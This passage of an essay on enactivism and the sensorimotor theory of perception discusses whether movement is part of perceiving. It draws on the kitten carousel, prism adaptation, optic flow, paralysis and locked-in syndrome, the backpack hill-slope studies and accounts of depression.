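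Terekhov and O'Regan nevertheless call space an invention, and they support this with an ingenious example. Their agent lives in a world of continuous musical notes and cannot move. It has a single hair cell, like those in the inner ear, and can change the pitch to which the cell responds best by adjusting the stiffness where the cell is attached. When someone transposes a chord, raising or lowering every note by the same interval, the agent can recover its earlier sensations by retuning the cell. It notices that the same retuning compensates for the shift of a single note or a chord, just as the same walk compensates for the shift of a ball or a chair. The agent thus acquires all the basic spatial ideas, with the musical scale as its unchanging medium and the interval between two chords as their relative position. Because pitch is not a place, Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that an agent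 can build a notion of space in a world that has none. They add that our own three-dimensional space might be only a convenient simplification.

An agent's abilities also affect which changes it treats as spatial. A simulated agent that could slide its retina but not rotate it learned about position but not orientation. An agent that could stretch its retina, in surroundings that often stretched too, would treat stretching as a kind of displacement. Terekhov and O'Regan make a good case here that what counts as spatial, in Poincaré's sense, depends on the agent.

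The claim that these agents invent the structure is harder to defend. Transposing a chord really does shift all its notes together, and if it didn't, the musical agent would have found nothing. Terekhov and O'Regan themselves require the changes in the surroundings to form a group, whether or not the surroundings are spatial. The musical agent contributes its way of exploring and whatever use it makes of the result. Terekhov and O'Regan even call its notion of space "incorrect", which makes sense only if there is a physical space for it to get wrong. By Poincaré's definition, the agent has just found a different space. Two years later, in their paper with Laflaquière, they wrote that a naive agent can discover the structure of the external space in which its body moves, and "discover" describes the rat and the robot arm in that paper better than "invent" does.

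The constituting reading captures something that the mathematics leaves out. A list of six rigid movements does not specify what is "here", "in front" or within reach. Photocell users perceive from a point at their fingertip, and Lenay and Steiner observe that the boundary between inside and outside shifts when people take up a device, so that everything that moves with the viewpoint counts as inside. This boundary could not exist without an agent, so an agent helps to constitute any space that has a "here" in it, in much the same limited way as a bacterium makes sucrose food. The simulated rat is little support for enactivists' stronger claims. It has no metabolism and nothing to gain or lose, so on their own account it does not make sense of its surroundings, yet it finds the same six movements as an animal whose life depends on them.

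The recoding result also helps to explain why a bird, a bee and a blind person with a cane all have to go round the same corner of a wall. Their senses are very different, but they can all move, and shifting or turning has the same structure for each. A rat that could not act could still register 27 kinds of change in the lights, but its own contribution would be zero, and 0 + 27 − 27 leaves no overlap from which to learn about space. Terekhov and O'Regan allow one exception, since an agent that knew in advance that there was space might be able to reconstruct it without acting.

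## Passive kittens and paralysed people: is movement part of perceiving or only a cause of it?

The photocell experiments could not show whether moving is part of perceiving or only a way of getting data to the brain. One way to investigate this is to carry an animal around without letting it control where it goes. The American psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in 1963, and enactivists have cited the result ever since.

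### The kitten carousel

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Held and Hein describe a small carousel designed to let two kittens see the same things while only one controlled what it saw. At one end of a bar, a kitten in a harness could walk round and turn. At the other end, a second kitten rode in a gondola, and a linkage passed the first kitten's movements on to it, so both saw the patterned walls move past in much the same way. The riding kitten could move its legs, but this didn't move the gondola. Ten pairs of kittens spent three hours a day in the carousel and otherwise lived in the dark.

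After 9 to 63 hours of exposure, depending on the pair, the kittens took the main test on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a board across the middle. A patterned surface lies just under the glass on one side of the board and far below the glass on the other, so an animal that sees the drop should step down on the shallow side. The active kittens did so in all 120 of their descents. The passive kittens did so in 64 of 120, about the rate expected by chance. Held and Hein then let eight of the passive kittens run about in the light for 48 hours and tested them again. This time the kittens behaved normally, so the carousel had done them no lasting harm.

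Held explained the result by distinguishing reafference, the stimulation that an animal causes by moving, from all other stimulation. In stable surroundings, each movement has a characteristic effect on the senses. A walking kitten can learn which effect goes with which movement, but a riding kitten has no movement of its own to connect with what it sees. In 1991, Varela, Thompson and Rosch cited the experiment as support for their view that animals see objects by visually guiding their actions, rather than by extracting features from an image.

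The cliff tests how a kitten acts, though, and only indirectly what it sees. Someone driven around a town for a month may see the streets as clearly as the driver does and still be unable to find the way. Similarly, a passive kitten might have seen the drop without having learned to adjust its steps in response.

Later experiments suggest that the failure was quite specific. In 1970, Hein and colleagues let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. When the kitten later used the eye that had been open during walking, it avoided the deep side of the cliff and stretched out its paws towards an approaching surface. With the other eye, it failed both tests. This makes it unlikely that passive kittens failed because riding had made them generally timid, since timidity would have affected the kitten whichever eye it used.

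The result is also difficult to reconcile with the idea that a kitten acquires practical knowledge of depth and then applies it to whatever it sees, because this kitten had the knowledge but couldn't use it with the other eye. Reaching turned out to be a separate ability. Kittens that had never seen their own paws would extend them when lowered towards an edge, but couldn't aim them, and they too had to learn to aim with each eye separately. In a later progress report, Hein added that kittens cannot learn to guide a reach by sight until they can guide their walking by sight. He suspected that eye movements provide an innate link on which the rest of this development depends.

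Human infants show a similar pattern. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that babies who had learned to avoid risky drops while crawling did not automatically avoid them when they began to walk. If seeing depth is a single ability, neither babies nor kittens seem to get all its practical benefits at once.

### Bored kittens and sleepy volunteers

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel experiment. In 1988, Richard Walk, who had helped to invent the visual cliff, and his colleagues asked whether the passive kittens had simply paid less attention. Some of their kittens watched toy cars race round a track. Others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads, which closed a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow one, although neither had walked in the light. Kittens with similar exposure to light but less to hold their attention did not learn.

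Walk and colleagues concluded that attention mattered and self-produced movement probably didn't. Their evidence supports the claim about attention better than the claim about movement, because the kittens that watched the cars often moved their heads, and those in the go-cart controlled their own travel. But the experiment does show that kittens can learn about depth without walking, which is a serious problem for anyone who took the carousel experiment to show that they must walk.

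Held's group had meanwhile run similar experiments on adults. When people look through prisms that shift the view sideways, they misplace things at first and then adapt. In a 1958 study, people marked where they saw the corners of a square. They adapted if they had watched their own hand while moving it, but not if an experimenter had moved it or if it had stayed still. In 1961, people who walked about wearing prisms adapted, while people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. In a 1964 study, people drove the wheelchair themselves and still did not adapt. Held concluded that the feedback has to come from the same kind of movement that the person is adapting. Enactivists can say instead that moving in a wheelchair is a new skill with its own standards of success. This view makes the testable prediction that people should adapt eventually, and sooner if they use wheelchairs every day.

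Many of these results did not hold up well. At least seven studies from 1964 to 1979 found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. Some critics proposed a simpler explanation for the hand experiments. Through a prism, people see the hand in one place and feel it in another, and this discrepancy is the same whoever moves the hand. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that self-produced movement helped people adapt but was not necessary. On the scale that de Jaegher and colleagues later proposed, this made it a contextual factor, which is weaker than an enabling one.

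Experimenters can't easily make anyone passive. In one experiment on reaching for sounds, researchers used a sling to move blindfolded participants' arms. Afterwards one participant said she had been practically asleep, and another said he had closely followed how his arm was moving. The researchers could not have told the two apart by watching. A person may have no part in starting a movement but still help control it, or have no control over it but still monitor it closely. Held and Hein took away the riding kittens' control over their travel, but if Walk was right, they also took away most of the kittens' reason to pay attention.

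Even if Held was right, his experiments concern learning. All the kittens could walk freely during the cliff test, so the difference between them must have come from their earlier experience. Most people need a teacher to learn to read, but the teacher is not part of their reading afterwards. Self-produced movement could likewise be necessary for learning to see depth without being part of seeing it.

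### The same flow, a different surface

The vision scientist Mark Wexler has studied what people see as they move, using optic flow, the pattern of motion across the eye when an observer or an object moves. Optic flow provides a good deal of information about depth, but some flows are ambiguous. For example, when you move towards a slanting surface that is also rotating, much the same flow could come from a surface that slants the opposite way and rotates differently. In experiments published in 2001, Wexler and colleagues found that people who produced such a flow by moving their own heads tended to see the slant correctly, while people who received the same flow passively tended to see the opposite slant. The visual system appears to be biased towards seeing objects as stationary relative to the ground. This requires information about the observer's own movement, which the flow alone does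 not determine.

People who move their heads get that information from several sources, including the inner ear and the neck. *Voluntary head movement and allocentric perception of space* (2003) therefore reports three experiments comparing voluntary movements with similar involuntary ones. People who moved their own heads were more likely than people moved by an experimenter to judge an object's motion relative to the room rather than to themselves. In a further condition, people moved themselves in a wheelchair with their hands, so they moved voluntarily but their motor command did not match the movement of their heads. The tendency to judge motion relative to the room then shrank or disappeared, so it depends on a motor command that fits the movement.

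You can try a rough version of this by closing one eye and gently pushing the other with a finger. As Overgaard (2012) points out in *Visual perception and self-movement*, the scene seems to move, but it stays put when you turn the eye in the normal way. In *Motor Signals Mediate Stationarity Perception*, Halow, Liu and colleagues study how people see their surroundings as stationary when they turn their heads. They describe mechanisms that compare the flow at the eyes with signals from the inner ear, and also find a role for motor signals.

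James Gibson would not have expected voluntary movement to matter so much. In his theory, animals perceive by picking up invariants, structures in the light that stay the same as the animal moves. For example, if a post on level ground is twice as tall as your eye height, the horizon crosses it exactly halfway up, however near you stand. You can find that this proportion is constant by walking towards the post or by riding towards it in a cart. Gibson wrote in 1967 that voluntary head movements might help to direct attention to invariants, but that "passive movements should be sufficient".

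On this view, movement is a means of getting the right input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, Susan Hurley named the general idea the "Input-Output Picture", in which changes in output are "merely a means to changes in input". Nobody denies that perception depends on action in this way, since you can't see what is behind you without turning round. The sensorimotor theory adds that movement is part of the invariant itself. In *Action-dependent invariants* (2008), Mossio and Taraborelli contrast this with Gibson's view that the invariant belongs to the light, and Thompson relies on their contrast. In the sensorimotor theory, the invariant belongs to the loop that runs from movement to sensory change and back, so a perceiver who moves helps to make it.

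Thompson counts Wexler's results as a successful prediction of the sensorimotor theory, which seems partly fair. If the light contained all the relevant information, the same flow should look the same to everybody. But a follower of Gibson can also count motor commands as a source of information, which makes the results unsurprising. Eleanor Gibson, who studied perceptual development and was married to James, had been much friendlier to Held's work than he was. More recently, Heras-Escribano and colleagues (2025) have argued that James Gibson's tradition can account for the bodily side of experience.

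The results also fit an internalist account. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it could keep a copy, use it to predict how the image should change, and treat any remaining change as motion in the world. The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed such a mechanism in 1950, and Held adapted it in 1961 but later dropped it from his explanations. *Depth perception by the active observer* (Wexler and Van Boxtel, 2005) reviews evidence that fits this account particularly well, namely that preparing and carrying out an action can affect how people see things in depth even when the action does not change what reaches their eyes. To the extent that preparation is enough, a process in the nervous system influences perception, rather than the movement of the head.

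Wexler's results also don't suggest that observers bring forth the slant. The people who moved their own heads saw it correctly, and the others tended to get it wrong. Calling these perceptions correct or wrong only makes sense if the displayed surface had a slant that did not depend on how anyone was coupled to it.

### Whether being carried about would be enough

Overgaard asks whether a creature could perceive solid objects if it had never moved itself. His example is a white coffee cup with writing on the far side. He can't see the writing from where he sits, yet the cup looks like a whole cup with a back. Noë calls this the problem of perceptual presence and answers that the hidden side is present to us because we can get to it by leaning over or turning the cup round.

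Overgaard accepts that this answer needs movement of some kind. Suppose the rim of the cup looks circular and then increasingly elliptical. The cup may be changing shape or tilting, or the observer may be moving. He argues that a creature with no notion that it could move or be moved could not understand the difference between a cup tilting and changing shape, because it could not think of going somewhere from which the rim would look circular again. Whatever it experienced would not be an object in space in our sense.

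Being moved would be enough, however. The inner ear registers acceleration, and a passenger on a train sees the whole landscape stream past, which no single moving object could produce. A creature that others had carried around enough could come to expect certain views if it were taken to the back of the cup. It could not choose to see the hidden side, and it would often have to depend on luck to find out what it was looking at. Overgaard grants that its life would be very different from ours, but thinks it could still perceive a cup.

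The kittens in the gondola are the closest anyone has come to producing such creatures, and they did badly. Overgaard mentions them only in a footnote, where he refers to doubts about the experiment and says that he is concerned with what is possible in principle. He could have added that the kittens, who spent a few hours a day in a small drum, did not get the rich variety of passive movement he requires, which includes being taken right round an object. His argument is a good reason to doubt that active movement is essential to perceiving objects. The sensorimotor theorist can still make the more modest claim that a perceiver must understand how things would look from elsewhere.

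### A man who could not move

Movement may only enable perception, even if perception fails without it. But if perception continues without movement, movement at that time was neither necessary for perception nor part of it.

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues inject him with the active ingredient of curare, a poison that stops nerves from moving the muscles. They wanted to know whether the drug also affected the mind, as some surgeons had supposed. Smith received about two and a half times the dose needed to stop his breathing, and his colleagues kept him alive with artificial respiration. When he recovered, he reported that he had been fully conscious throughout and that his senses had worked normally. He could also describe what had happened around him.

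The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa used cases of this sort against Noë in *Understanding the Embodiment of Perception* (2007). Some surgical patients, given a paralysing drug and too weak an anaesthetic, have also woken during the operation and later reported what they heard and felt. If perceiving consists in exploring the world with one's body, these people should have perceived nothing, but they seem to have perceived a great deal. The evidence depends on their memories, but a patient who can repeat what the surgeon said very likely heard it.

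An enactivist might say that stillness can be part of an activity. A piece of music includes its rests, and someone who pauses while feeling a sponge is still feeling it. This is reasonable for a pause of a few seconds in a life full of movement, but less convincing when the person did not move at all during the whole episode.

Noë replies that the theory never required movement at every moment. *Action in Perception*, a review of his 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says the book's main claim is that perceptual awareness depends constitutively on the perceiver's sensorimotor knowledge. In *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) says that his view might better have been called "sensorimotor knowledge enactivism", because perception depends on knowledge of the contingencies "rather than the mere fact of their obtaining". Smith had lost the use of his muscles, but he still knew how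 his view of the ceiling would shift if he turned his head.

This answers Aizawa's objection in its simplest form, but having the knowledge can't be enough for seeing. Smith would have had the same knowledge in dreamless sleep, when he saw nothing. O'Regan and Noë required from the start that a perceiver be currently using the knowledge, and Kim (2024), in *Naïve realism and sensorimotor theory*, also says the theory requires perceivers to possess and exercise it. For a paralysed man, exercising it presumably means anticipating how things would look if he moved. Internalists will welcome this, since anticipation is the kind of thing that brains are supposed to do.

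The reply also makes the theory's slogans harder to take literally. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) uses the example of a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered space to introduce the idea that perceiving is a way of acting. Tapping is action in the ordinary sense, and Smith did nothing of that kind on the table. By 2021 Noë was more cautious, writing that we are not all "heroic explorers" and that perceiving is better understood as habitual activity. He says that a habit belongs to the whole animal even when the animal doesn't control it, and that a theory that leaves out the whole animal at the start will not recover it by studying the brain. But a person can have a habit without exercising it, as someone lying in bed still has the habit of looking both ways before crossing a road.

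### Dreams and the brain alone

Dreams seem to remove the surroundings as well as the movement. A sleeper with closed eyes and slack muscles may seem to be walking down a street. Ned Block and Jesse Prinz, the internalists who objected to the argument from sensory substitution, say that perceptual experience depends directly on the brain. In his 2005 review of Noë's book, Block asked what minimum would guarantee a given experience, and he thought the usual answer, a certain brain state, was still the best one. On this view, bodily movement greatly influences the brain, but the experience would be the same if something else had put the brain in that state.

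In *Enactive Vision*, Myin and Degenaar reply to Block and Prinz from a radical enactivist position. They say that experience at any moment depends both on current interaction and on attunement, a sensitivity to how stimulation changes with movement, acquired through past interaction. Even feeling a whole bottle with a few fingertips depends on having handled bottles before. In dreams, mental imagery and paralysis, experience depends almost entirely on past interaction. They call such experiences derivative and think they show how deeply sensorimotor interaction shapes us.

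Their best evidence that attunement matters comes from glasses that turn the image upside down or swap left and right. When people first put them on, the scene seems to swing whenever they turn their heads. If experience depended only on the pattern of light, the world should look inverted but steady. After six to ten days of moving about, many wearers can again see where things are and the swinging has stopped, although some researchers have failed to find that the scene ever looks upright. People who keep their chins on a rest adapt very little, and the change seems to be in where they feel their limbs are, not in how things look. Adaptation may also be patchy. A wearer can come to see cars in the right places while their number plates still look like mirror writing, which would be odd if vision were a single inner picture that the brain turned upright.

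So a person's history of movement strongly affects what that person sees. Myin and Degenaar also insist that the changes this history leaves behind need not be representations. A bird's wings suit the air because of a long history of flight, but nobody thinks they represent the air. This is a good reply to someone who assumes that every trace of the past in the brain must describe it, but it doesn't answer Block, who needs only the claim that the traces are enough for perception, whether or not they are representations.

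A thing's history can be part of what makes it the kind of thing it is. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of sunburn. A red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical patch caused by a heat lamp is not sunburn. Perhaps an experience likewise counts as seeing softness or redness only if it has the right history of interaction. But the patch from the lamp would hurt just as much. If experiences are like that, their history determines what we should call them but not how they feel, which depends on the present state of the body.

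Thompson makes a different argument against brain-only views in a 2025 paper for a special issue marking twenty years of *Action in Perception*. His target is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and that we directly experience only the content of its predictive model, which is why the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination". Thompson objects that if this theory were true, scientists would know the brains they study only as further contents of the model, and the theory would undermine its own starting point. That is a real problem for anyone who says we directly experience only a model, but Block and Prinz don't have to say this. They can hold that a brain state is enough for an experience, and that we perceive an ordinary table by having an experience that comes about in the normal way.

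### Why coupling may not be enough

Aizawa also makes a more general objection with Fred Adams in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They argue that a thing isn't part of a process just because the process is coupled to it. One of their examples is the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms up and so switches the heating off. The strip and the room affect each other, but only the strip bends. Similarly, an eye movement can change what the brain receives, and the brain can direct the next eye movement, while seeing goes on entirely in the brain.

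The objection rules out a careless inference, but it can't show that coupled things are never parts of a single process. Two people who waltz together are coupled, and both are part of the waltz. If one leaves, the other may keep up the steps but is no longer waltzing with anybody. Whether perceiving is more like the bending strip or the waltz depends on what we take perceiving to be. Dreams suggest that feeling as if one sees an apple is like the bending strip, since it can happen without an apple. Actually seeing an apple is more like the waltz, because the apple has to be there too.

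This matters a great deal for the view Kim defends, which is a form of naive realism. Naive realists hold that perceiving is a relation of direct acquaintance with things that exist independently of the mind, so the apple on the desk is itself part of the experience of seeing it. They can answer the argument from dreams by saying that dreaming of an apple is a different sort of state from seeing one, even if the dreamer can't tell. Kim adds sensorimotor anticipation to explain how we experience the apple's hidden parts. We are acquainted with the side facing us, and we anticipate how the rest would come into view if we moved.

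If Kim is right, perceiving extends beyond the brain, and Adams and Aizawa's objection fails in this case. But enactivists could be right about where perception takes place without being right that we bring forth a world. On Kim's view the apple is part of the seeing, and the view works only if the apple exists independently of being seen.

Losing the argument would weaken their position more. The sensorimotor case for the constituting reading starts from the claim that movement is part of perceiving, then treats the object perceived as a stable pattern of interaction. If movement only enables perception, the pattern looks more like a perceiver's evidence about an object than like the object itself. The enacted environment would then lose the shapes, edges and distances that Thompson wants to include in it. Some of it would remain, because animals would still select what they respond to and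 physically alter their surroundings. Sucrose would also still be food only because of what a cell's metabolism does with it, since that argument never depended on where perceiving takes place.

In the anniversary paper, Thompson considers an intermediate position that Noë took in 2004. Noë denied that the perceptual world depends on our biology for its existence, and said only that our biology gives us access to it in a certain way. Thompson reads this to mean that our activity is constitutive of how the world appears, while the world itself exists independently. He worries that this leaves "offstage" a world as it is when no one perceives it, much like Immanuel Kant's unknowable things in themselves. In his view, the word "world" already refers to the situations that living beings find themselves in.

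The halfway position seems better than Thompson allows. It fits Wexler's experiments, in which movement changed how a surface looked and also helped people judge its slant correctly. It also need not make the world unknowable, since someone who sees a surface wrongly while sitting still can see it correctly by moving. Noë has since come closer to Thompson's language, but his reason is that acting in the world means "to alter the world and so, in that sense, to make it". Someone who rearranges a room makes it in that sense, which is much closer to physically making an environment than to constituting one by perceiving it.

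### Locked in

Another reply to the argument from paralysis is that paralysis is rarely complete. In locked-in syndrome, which usually follows damage to the brainstem, people are awake and aware but almost entirely unable to move. Most can still blink and move their eyes up and down, so they can explore a little with their eyes. But they hear well without being able to turn their heads towards a sound, and if hearing consisted in bodily exploration, it ought to have faded along with the movement. The reply also doesn't help with Smith, whose muscles the drug had paralysed.

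Miriam Kyselo and Ezequiel Di Paolo see the condition as a more serious problem. In *Locked-in Syndrome* (2015), they argue that the sensorimotor approach can account for these patients only by reducing the body's role to a historical one. Their criticism applies to the idea of derivative experience, which makes the patient's perception depend on a body that used to move. An internalist could also accept that the body matters only because of what it once did.

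They think the original variety of enactivism does better because it never identified the body with its movements. In their view, autonomy and sense-making are what make a body a living one, and paralysis ends neither. Some locked-in patients learn to operate a computer through a device that reads their brain activity. Learning this is hard work and involves trial, error and correction, like learning any other skill, although little or none of it is visible from outside. Directing one's attention is also something a person does.

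This is a more believable picture of someone with locked-in syndrome than a brain cut off from a useless body. The body still breathes or needs a machine to breathe for it, and it still gets hungry and sore. But the claim that perception is activity has changed its meaning. When "activity" meant walking, reaching and looking, an experimenter could test the claim by taking the activity away. If the word also covers attention and staying alive, no case of paralysis can disprove the claim, because nobody perceives anything without being alive. Internalists, who put attention in the brain, can accept most of this broader claim too.

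Kyselo and Di Paolo's version does have testable consequences, though not ones that can be tested by stopping people from moving. If a perceiver's living body matters as much as they say, then changes in its condition, such as exhaustion or fear, should affect what a person perceives even while standing still.

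## A hill that looks steeper to a tired walker: feeling as part of the environment

A hill may look steeper to a walker carrying a heavy pack at the end of a long day than it did in the morning. The slope is the same, and the walker still knows how the view would change with each step. The sensorimotor theory does little to explain the difference, because none of the rules linking movement to sensory input has changed. In *Bodily Affects as Prenoetic Elements in Enactive Perception* (2013), the philosophers Matt Bower and Shaun Gallagher complain that the theory leaves out hunger, fatigue and mood. They call such states "prenoetic", meaning that they shape what people perceive without people having to notice them.

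O'Regan, Myin and Noë gave feeling some role in their account through "alerting capacity", the power of some stimulation to seize a person's attention, as a sudden bang does. But alerting capacity is a stimulus's effect on anyone within range, so it doesn't explain why a hill is supposed to look steeper to the same person in the evening, when they are tired.

Original enactivists reject the common view that a walker first sees a slope of a certain steepness and then feels daunted by it. Evan Thompson and Mog Stapleton argue in *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (2009) that sense-making is as much emotional as cognitive, because an agent with something to gain or lose cannot be indifferent to what it meets. In *The Feeling Body* (2014), the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti calls this basic lack of indifference "primordial affectivity" and attributes it to all living things, including those too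 simple to have emotions. Gauld, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), in *From analytic to synthetic-organizational pluralisms*, describe it as the condition that makes specific emotions and moods possible. Colombetti also holds that a racing heart and tense muscles are part of finding a dog threatening, and she objects to theories in which the mind first appraises a situation and then sets off a reaction in the body.

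If this is right, affect helps determine what there is for an agent to perceive and do. That is easy to accept about some features of a hill. A 70 kg walker does about 16 per cent more lifting work when carrying an 11 kg pack, so how climbable the hill is must be relative to the walker's condition, whatever the walker feels. It would be much more surprising if the pack also changed how steep the hill looked, and psychologists have argued for more than 25 years about whether it does.

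### Students with backpacks

In 1999 the psychologists Mukul Bhalla and Dennis Proffitt asked students to judge two hills, with slopes of 5° and 31°, while wearing a backpack weighing a sixth to a fifth of their body weight. The students estimated each slope in degrees, then adjusted a flat disc until the angle it displayed looked the same as the hill's. They also tilted a board with one hand, without looking at it, until it felt parallel to the hill. Compared with people who had judged hills without a backpack, the students gave higher estimates in degrees for the gentle hill and set the disc steeper for both hills, but they set the board no differently.

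In other experiments in the same paper, runners judged hills to be steeper after a tiring run, and people aged 60 to 87 judged them steeper than younger adults did. Proffitt concluded that perceptions "relate body and goals to the opportunities and costs of acting", as quoted in *Multiscale Enaction Model (MEM)*, a 2014 paper that uses these results to support an enactive account of vision. On his theory, a hill looks steeper to people who would find it harder to climb, which discourages them from wasting energy on it.

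The unseen board complicates any attempt to use these results to support enactivism. Bhalla and Proffitt took it to measure the vision that guides action rather than conscious vision. If they were right, the load changed how the hill looked but not the vision that guides action, whereas an enactivist would expect the two to change together. Durgin, Ruff and Russell (2012), in *Constant Enough*, doubt that the board measures the vision that guides action, since tilting a board by hand has no obvious connection with stepping onto a hill. They suspect that the board is just less open to bias than a spoken estimate.

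### What the participants guessed

Durgin and colleagues also point out that the backpack study was not a true experiment. All the students wore backpacks. The people without backpacks were passers-by whom Bhalla and Proffitt had tested on another occasion, so the groups differed in more than what they carried.

Another problem is that if someone hands you a heavy backpack and asks how steep a hill is, you may well guess what answer they expect. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Durgin and colleagues described a similar backpack study, about distance, to 31 people and asked what the experimenter was trying to show. Twenty said the backpack was supposed to affect judgements of distance, and 16 of those said it would make the distances seem longer.

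They then randomly assigned 30 women to three groups and showed them hills in virtual reality. One group wore no backpack. Another wore an 11.3 kg backpack without an explanation. The third wore a backpack of the same weight but was told it held equipment for the headset, with some short cables to make this believable. The four hills in the main test had slopes of 7° to 28°, averaging 17.5°.

| Group | Average verbal estimate | Standard deviation |
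|---|---|---|
| No backpack | 29.3° | 15.0° |
| Backpack, explained as equipment | 28.5° | 5.2° |
| Backpack, unexplained | 36.7° | 8.7° |

Everyone overestimated the slopes, as people usually do, but estimates were 8° higher with an unexplained backpack than with an explained one of the same weight, so the weight can't account for that difference. This is good evidence that guessing can produce the whole effect. It is weak evidence that the load contributes nothing, because each group had only ten people, and the estimates of the group without a backpack varied so much that the true effect of an explained backpack could plausibly lie anywhere from about 11° less to 10° more.

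Other work by the same group fills part of this gap. In *Who Is Being Deceived?* (2009), Durgin, Baird and colleagues told some participants that the backpack held equipment for recording muscle activity. Those who believed this gave the same estimates as people without backpacks. The highest estimates came from people who had guessed the experiment's purpose and also said that the backpack had affected them. Durgin and colleagues consider that last detail significant, because someone who simply saw a steeper hill could not know that the backpack was responsible. In *The Social Psychology Of Perception Experiments* (2012), Durgin, Klein and colleagues moved outdoors to a large real hill and again concluded that social demands might be mainly responsible for the altered judgements.

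An enactivist could reply that a load's meaning matters as well as its weight. To the wearer, a backpack that belongs to the headset is just equipment, while an unexplained one is a burden, and this difference might change how steep the hill looks. This explanation would fit the results, but it would fit almost any other results too, unless the enactivist could say in advance which loads will count as burdens. It also doesn't explain why the effect was concentrated among people who had worked out the purpose of the experiment.

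The sensorimotor theory gives a reason to doubt that tiredness changes how steep things look. Durgin and colleagues think that people experience a stable world because they can predict how its appearance will change as they move. For example, a downhill slope looks much steeper from a few steps back than from its edge. Hardly anyone notices this, perhaps because the change follows so regularly from walking. If apparent steepness also varied with every temporary burden, these predictions would be less reliable.

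### Distortions that ought to cancel out

The backpack study was one of hundreds that seemed to show that desires, emotions or beliefs change what people see. In another, described in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* (Firestone, 2019), people made thirsty by salty pretzels more often saw ambiguous surfaces as transparent. *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2016) reviewed this literature and concluded that none of it provided compelling evidence for such effects. It traced the results to a few recurring mistakes, such as confusing what people see with what they judge, and ignoring participants' guesses about the experiment's purpose.

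Their most useful idea comes from an old mistake about El Greco, who painted unusually tall, thin figures. Some people proposed that an eye defect stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his canvas as well, so a faithful copy of what he saw would have had normal proportions. Similarly, if a condition really distorts how things look, the distortion should cancel out when people use something equally distorted to report it.

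Firestone and Scholl applied this to a finding that people holding a wide pole judge a gap to be narrower. They had people match the gap with a second gap instead of a tape measure. If the pole made gaps look narrower, it should have affected both gaps equally, and the effect should have disappeared from people's matches. The effect remained, so the pole must have influenced their answers in some other way.

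In 2018, *Trapped in a tight spot* reported a similar failure with padded gloves, which made people's hands wider. People wearing the gloves judged gaps to be narrower even when they didn't intend to put a hand through, although Proffitt's successors predict this effect only in people who do. When the wearers did intend to reach through, but were given a cover story for why their hand was near the gap, the effect vanished.

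### Where the dispute stands

Recent attempts to produce the effect while controlling for guessing have mostly failed. Schaffer, Greer and Shaffer (2019), in *Manipulation of expended effort and intent does not affect estimates of slant*, observed that nobody had compared hill judgements between separate groups who had exerted themselves to different degrees. They made that comparison, checked that the effort had been real, and found that it made no difference to estimates of slope or distance. In *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* (2021), people found walking with a full backpack harder than with an empty one and walked more slowly, but their distance estimates stayed the same, and a statistical test gave moderate support for no difference. In 2006, Hutchison's *Energy Expenditure and Distance Perception* had also failed to find an effect of backpacks on distance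 estimates.

*Does who I am and what I feel determine what I see* (MacIntyre, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 experiments, with 3,195 participants, on bodily state and the perception of space. The results were mixed for carried loads and conflicting for fatigue, but older people and people with low blood sugar consistently judged hills to be steeper or distances longer. The review rated every experiment as having a high risk of bias, so the consistent results may only reflect weaknesses the experiments shared.

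Guessing could explain the effects of a backpack more easily than differences between people who arrive in different physical conditions. In *Painful distortions*, MacIntyre, Braithwaite and Stanton (2024) found that 50 people with painful knee arthritis judged hills to be steeper than 50 people without pain did. This fits the idea that pain makes a hill look more forbidding. But knee pain can't be assigned at random, so the groups may also have differed in how much they walked or how cautiously they answered. Some older results have a similar problem. *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant* points out that Bhalla and Proffitt's comparison of fit and unfit people was partly a comparison of men and women.

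The follow-up, *Assessing visuospatial perception in clinical and healthy populations* (2025), tested people with and without knee pain twice, a week apart. Their judgements of steepness were consistent enough that the paper recommends the task. But one person's uphill estimate would have to change by about 18° to be confidently distinguished from measurement error, which is more than twice the difference the unexplained backpack made. Averaging over many people reduces that problem, but it doesn't show whether a consistently high estimate comes from how the hill looks or from how the person uses numbers, which the paper acknowledges is still disputed.

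Wearing a backpack probably changes how steep people say a hill is, not how steep it looks to them. The evidence that fatigue makes hills look steeper is weak, and whether lasting conditions such as age and pain do so is unresolved. Enactivists who cite the hill as a proven example of feeling shaping perception are relying on one of the field's less secure results.

### A world without possibilities

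Depression may be a better test of Colombetti's claim, which doesn't depend on degrees of slope. In his memoir *Darkness Visible* (1990), the novelist William Styron recalled that the farmhouse he had loved for thirty years seemed almost palpably ominous when his spirits were at their lowest. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe collected many similar accounts for *Experiences of Depression* (2015). People say that the world looks different, that things seem distant or pointless, and that nothing could ever change. Ratcliffe argues that they have lost whole kinds of possibility. Someone who is merely bored can still sense that tomorrow might be better, but some severely depressed people can no longer sense that possibility at all.

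According to the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs, people usually pay little attention to their bodies while they are busy doing things, but in severe depression the body feels heavy and gets in the way, and things no longer attract the person. Severe depression therefore resembles the walker's tiredness, although a night's sleep won't cure it.

Enactive psychiatrists read such reports as describing a change in sense-making. Gauld and colleagues give the example of severe social anxiety, in which a person watches for signs of disapproval, feels their body react, overestimates the danger and stays away, and so cannot get what they need from other people. They locate the disorder in this whole loop, not just in the brain. Depression seems to fit the pattern too. Someone who sees no point in ringing a friend doesn't ring, and after a while the friend stops ringing as well. The person then has less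 to do, as anybody could confirm. Here feeling has changed the person's surroundings through the person's actions, as when an agent physically makes its environment.

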